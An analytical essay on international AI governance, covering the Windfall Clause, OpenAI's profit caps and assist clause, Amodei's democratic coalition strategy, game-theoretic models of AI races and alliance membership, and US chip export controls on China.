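Some proposals ask companies to share their profits instead of limiting what they build. The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in a 2020 report of the same name, would make such a promise legally binding.

The size of the donation depends on the company's profits as a share of the world's total economic output. The report's illustrative schedule works like income tax, with a higher rate on each successive bracket. If world output is $120 trillion, the brackets are:

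| Part of annual profit | As a share of world output | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $120 billion | Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above $12 trillion | Above 10% | 50% |

A company with a profit of $2 trillion would owe nothing on the first $120 billion, $10.8 billion on the next $1.08 trillion and $160 billion on the last $800 billion. The total is $170.8 billion, or 8.5% of its profit. A company with a profit of $500 billion would owe $3.8 billion, and one with a profit of $15 trillion would owe about $3.67 trillion, nearly a quarter of its profit.

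When O'Keefe and colleagues published their report, no company had ever earned far more than the first threshold in a normal year, so signing would have cost almost nothing. In exchange, a company might attract idealistic staff, gain public goodwill and reduce the risk that a government would later seize its profits. They also argued that American company law would probably allow the promise, because directors may make reasonable donations that serve the company's long-term interests.

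The promise is easiest to make while nobody knows which company will win, and that period is ending. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about $132 billion in 2025 and would have owed about $120 million on this schedule. A company that now expects to earn trillions stands to lose real money by signing. Its investors could also prefer a competitor that had not signed, unless all the leading companies signed together. And a company might avoid the payment by moving profits to a business the contract did not cover.

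No leading AI company is known to have adopted the clause, but OpenAI once had something similar. From 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could earn at most $1 billion. Anything above the caps would go to its non-profit parent. In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if the price rises enough. It gained a valuable stake immediately but gave up a claim to nearly everything above the caps if OpenAI became extremely successful, which was the case the caps were meant for.

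### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The purpose was to prevent a late race in which neither side had time for safety.

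OpenAI has never announced that a rival has met this condition, and the clause gives outsiders no way to make it do so. OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, and whether it had the right values. Pachocki now thinks that breakthroughs in AI that improves itself could come within months, so it may soon be harder to dispute that a rival is close, though a dispute about its values could continue indefinitely.

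The promise was also easier to make in 2018, when OpenAI was a non-profit without outside shareholders. A company seeking $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion would have to tell its investors that it was going to help a competitor win. Competition authorities might also object, since two of the leading developers would in effect become one. In their November essay, Altman and Brockman value competition partly because it "helps prevent a concentration of power", and the limits they propose would leave every company in business.

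## How the fear of being left behind changes the choice to join

Governments, like AI companies, fear being left behind, and some strategists want to use that fear to recruit members for an alliance. The fear gives a state a reason to join whoever is ahead, but also a reason to build its own AI as fast as it can.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would take the lead in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, expanding quickly, and blocking or delaying adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment.

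As Amodei describes it, the coalition would use AI to gain military superiority (the stick) and offer a share of AI's benefits (the carrot) to more and more countries in return for their support. Its worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain as everyone else.

Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, but Eisenhower wanted the Soviet Union to help run that scheme, while Amodei's coalition would exclude its main rival until the rival conceded. The penalty for staying out is also far more severe than a climate club's tariff, because military inferiority threatens a country's independence. That gives a country outside the coalition a strong reason to resist before the coalition pulls ahead.

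In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argued against selling China any chips or chip-making tools. He thinks that China is several years behind in mass-producing frontier chips, and that the decisive period for AI will probably fall within those years. Each generation of AI can help build the next, so an early lead might keep growing, and on this view exclusion has to work for only a few years.

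The same essay recommends that democracies use AI to weaken autocracies from the inside, so China's leaders would have reason to doubt that the coalition would leave them in power once they stopped competing.

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. His main objection is that nobody knows how to control AI far more capable than people, so the winner of the race might lose control of what it built. The strength of this objection depends on how likely such a catastrophe is and how much a race adds to the danger.

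### How rivalry reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

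A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the best team wins, but its safety level can be no higher than its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between them. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety level below 0.2, which would leave it with a chance of success below 20%. If it lets the leader win, it has a 40% chance of getting half the value of its own success, which is worth as much as a 20% chance of succeeding itself. It therefore has no reason to overtake. If the lead shrank to 0.1, or enmity rose to 1, the leader's safety level would fall to 0.2.

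Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall chance of disaster. The table uses μ = 1:

| Teams | Value of a rival's success | Disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Disaster if everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0% | 19% |
| 5 | 0 | 80% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0% | 39% |

Sharing the prize makes an AI race safer because the loser has less to fear. If two teams know each other's capabilities, believably promising the loser half the value of winning cuts the risk from 67% to 42%. The promise works even if the teams never merge or sign a safety treaty.

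Having fewer teams also helps in most cases, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge. But an alliance may merge some teams while making the remaining rivals more hostile. Suppose five separate teams each value a rival's success at 0.5, then form two hostile blocs that value it at 0. The risk stays at about 67%. (This ignores any advantage that the blocs gain by pooling their skills.)

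The last two columns show that the danger increases when teams know each other's progress, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners. This is a problem for an alliance whose inspectors reveal each member's progress. However, the model includes only one race, so nobody can use the information to catch and punish cheating.

### What a leader and a laggard gain by joining

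In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) study AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove what the chip had done or stop it from breaking agreed rules. They also ask whether two rival powers would sign an agreement that relied on such chips.

They set the value of the shared outcome, in which both powers keep their position and avoid the main risks, at 1. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. A state's expected value from racing is then:

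value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning

A state joins if its expected payoff from racing is less than 1. That payoff is the value of winning, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and the state's chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie use 1.5 as an example for the value of winning and 10% for the chance of catastrophe. A leader with an 80% chance of winning gets 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 by racing, so it narrowly prefers to stay out. A laggard with a 20% chance gets only 0.27, so it joins.

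| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe | Leader's value from racing | Laggard's value from racing | Who joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10% | 0.86 | 0.22 | Both |
| 1.5 | 10% | 1.08 | 0.27 | Laggard |
| 1.5 | 20% | 0.96 | 0.24 | Both |
| 2 | 10% | 1.44 | 0.36 | Laggard |
| 2 | 40% | 0.96 | 0.24 | Both |
| 6 | 10% | 4.32 | 1.08 | Neither |

If the value of winning is 1.5, the leader joins once it puts the chance of catastrophe above about 17%. The example's 10% chance is partly based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. Aarne and Petrie use a higher figure because an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous than the future the researchers had in mind.

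The value of winning is even harder to estimate. A government that mainly wants to keep what it has would put it near 1, but one that values each extra piece of territory or wealth as much as the last could put it between 2 and 10.

In most of these cases the leader is the one reluctant to join, and threatening outsiders with exclusion does not persuade it. The laggard could offer it concessions instead. In the paper's first example, the leader needs a little more than 0.08 to join, while the laggard gains 0.73. If they can transfer value, they could agree on terms that favour the leader, such as the larger share of votes the United States had in Intelsat.

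Overconfidence can prevent a deal. If each side thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, each values racing at 0.81, and both join. If each thinks it has an 80% chance, both race, even though at most one of them can be right.

The laggard's decision also depends on getting an equal agreement, which Amodei's coalition does not offer. Suppose the coalition's benefits are worth only 0.6 to the laggard, while racing is worth 0.27. The laggard should join only if it sees more than a 45% chance that the coalition will keep its promise. If it values winning at 3 instead of 1.5, that threshold rises to 90%. A state that sees AI as decisive may therefore be harder to recruit, even when it is unlikely to win.

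Aarne and Petrie admit that losing to another country is probably better than human extinction. If losing is worth 0.3, racing becomes worth 1.13 to the leader and 0.49 to the laggard, so both have less reason to join. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a better outcome for losers makes the race safer. An alliance that shares AI's benefits with outsiders may therefore reduce the danger of a race but attract fewer members.

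### Sharing technology to keep a laggard out of the race

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models two states that respond to each other over many rounds. In each round, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. Ordinary discoveries bring immediate benefits. At some unknown point, a discovery will produce transformative AI, which benefits the state that reaches it first and harms the other.

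The states can make a deal in which the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, they race from then on.

In one high-stakes example, the deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the gap is one, the laggard prefers to try to overtake. If the gap is three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it prefers not to share. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It occurs when ordinary AI is valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep researching without a deal. When ordinary AI is worth less, a distant laggard may give up.

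Higher stakes can make a deal easier because the leader also fears losing. If the harm from losing falls from 4 to 1 in the same example, no agreement is possible, whatever the size of the gap, because the leader has too little to fear from a race.

Paying a laggard in cash to stop its research sometimes works, but it can fail where sharing technology succeeds. While the laggard does no research, the leader moves further ahead, until the laggard is too far behind to resume the race if the payments stop. A laggard that foresees this refuses the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to return to the race if the leader cheats.

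The medicines and hosted AI models offered by Amodei's coalition might greatly improve life in a country that had stopped competing, but they would not help it compete again if the coalition withdrew them. The alternative is to share technology that would make a broken agreement more dangerous, as nuclear suppliers did with some of their customers.

Stafford and Trager also find that a deal is sometimes possible even if the leader cannot detect secret research or the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered. Better information can still help, because states that interact repeatedly can punish the cheating they detect.

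Stafford and Trager present the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a real example of such a deal. It is an imperfect example because many suppliers also sold to outsiders. But they cite a 2020 study by Gibbons, which found that the prospect of civilian nuclear technology persuaded some states to join after suppliers tightened their conditions.

### China's response to chip controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, estimates that the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). In the first half of 2026, Nvidia had 34% and the Chinese company Huawei 28%, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*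 (2026) says Huawei's Eric Xu claims that the company's chips now outsell Nvidia's in China.

Nvidia's share fell partly because the United States banned some of its sales, but China's government also chose to replace Nvidia's chips. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for a 25% fee. By then, the Associated Press reports, the Chinese government was encouraging companies to use domestic chips. The offer was therefore worth less to China than it would have been in 2022. Europe had responded similarly to American limits on rocket launches by building Ariane.

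Chinese chips have not fully replaced Nvidia's, though. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Nvidia still leads in the most demanding work. Chinese companies got around the controls by renting Nvidia computing power in data centres abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on these rentals too.

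AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) describes the early effects. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan, more than $4 billion, on Nvidia chips in 2027. It may now move up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and computing to Chinese suppliers. Those suppliers can't meet demand, partly because the new rules also limit their use of foreign chip factories. The AI company Z.AI has fallen behind schedule on its next leading model, and Chinese cloud companies' total AI investment is likely to slow. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

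The controls have therefore slowed Chinese AI and encouraged China to make its own chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on hardware alone will largely fail because AI progress now depends less on chips. The delays since November suggest chips still matter a great deal, at least in the short term.

There is less evidence that the controls drew China towards an agreement. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). On 11 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States also hoped to exchange practices for testing models (凤凰网, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能*, 2026). On 19 November Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI,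 according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The United States had tightened the chip restrictions just before that meeting, but the two governments had already planned the dialogue in September. Shared concern about accidents explains the talks at least as well as the older controls do, although those controls may have contributed. The September announcement followed weeks of growing calls for stricter AI regulation, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). None of these announcements limits frontier training or gives China chips in return for restraint.

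The United States has not publicly told China which safety commitments would end the export controls, and it offered to sell the H200 chip for money rather than in exchange for such commitments. China's response so far therefore tests the penalty in Amodei's plan but not the reward.

### Open-weight models as an outside option

A country that an alliance excludes can still download an open-weight model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. A three-month delay matters little for schools, offices and most public services. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how China uses open-source AI to court other countries.

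The delay matters more for cyberdefence, where an attacker with a newer model may find flaws first. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The comparison with public models leaves out restricted ones such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

The European Union was still trying to get access to Mythos in July 2026, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), but it did have access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. A European Commission spokesperson stressed that the EU had "one clear line" about its sovereignty. Being excluded from the newest model was a loss for the EU, but having a second American supplier reduced that loss.

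An open-weight model is also of limited use to a country without the chips to run it, so an alliance that controls chips can still pressure outsiders, though they may be able to rent computing power elsewhere.

The November restrictions may also weaken this outside option. AsiaOne reports that Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, has warned that losing computing power abroad could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. If each new model comes out three months behind the frontier, it would be nine months behind by the time it is replaced on a six-month schedule, and 15 months behind on a yearly one.

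Even then, other open-weight models would remain. Raschka put the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the best closed models. To deny outsiders good models, an American alliance would have to restrain American companies as well as Chinese ones.

### When exclusion attracts members and when it creates rivals

Babic and Wong reject the idea that AI is a race in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (2026). They compare AI to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Each does best by cooperating if the others do too, but mistrust can leave them all with rabbits. Babic and Wong argue that a breakdown in communication could lead countries to overestimate the threat from one another or to use AI recklessly in a conflict.

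One country's use of a medical AI model doesn't stop another from using it, but two countries can't both have military superiority over each other. Under Aarne and Petrie's assumptions, racing is worth only 0.68 to each of two evenly matched states, so AI is a stag hunt for them, meaning each does best by cooperating if the other does too. It isn't a stag hunt for a leader with an 80% chance of winning the race.

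Exclusion can therefore attract some states and turn others into rivals, depending on their circumstances:

| | Exclusion is more likely to attract a state | Exclusion is more likely to create a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | It can't get a good one for years | It can build one, or another bloc will supply it |
| Terms of entry | It knows the conditions and can meet them | It has no way in, or joining threatens its government |
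| Members' discipline | They all refuse to supply it | Some make exceptions when it suits them |
| Protection if it joins | It could compete again if members broke their promises | It would have to trust a much stronger coalition |

Most middle-sized countries are closer to the first column. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* estimates that private AI investment in the United States was almost $286 billion in 2025. Five American technology companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and other capital in 2026. No group of middle powers could match that, so they have good reason to seek access through an alliance. But they can also turn to open-weight models or a rival supplier, which limits what they will concede to join.

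China is closer to the second column. It is large enough to finance its own chip industry and has no clear path to joining an American-led coalition. American policy has also been inconsistent. In CEPA's *Pax Silica*, the technology policy specialist Pablo Chavez describes the H200 chip sales as "discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington". Partners that see the United States profit from an exception have less reason to refuse profitable sales of their own.

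Exclusion can also affect how safely the leader develops AI. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead allows more safety, while greater enmity reduces it. If chip controls double the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.4, but the rival's fear and resentment raise enmity from 0.5 to 1, the safety level stays at 0.4. The controls would make the race safer only if they increased the lead proportionally more than they increased enmity.

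Amodei's argument for exclusion is strongest if powerful AI arrives within a few years, before China can make enough advanced chips. But a short deadline would also give China's government more reason to steal models, skip safety tests or threaten force while it still could. If powerful AI takes longer, China has more time to build its own supply of chips, and the United States loses much of what it could have offered in return for restraint.
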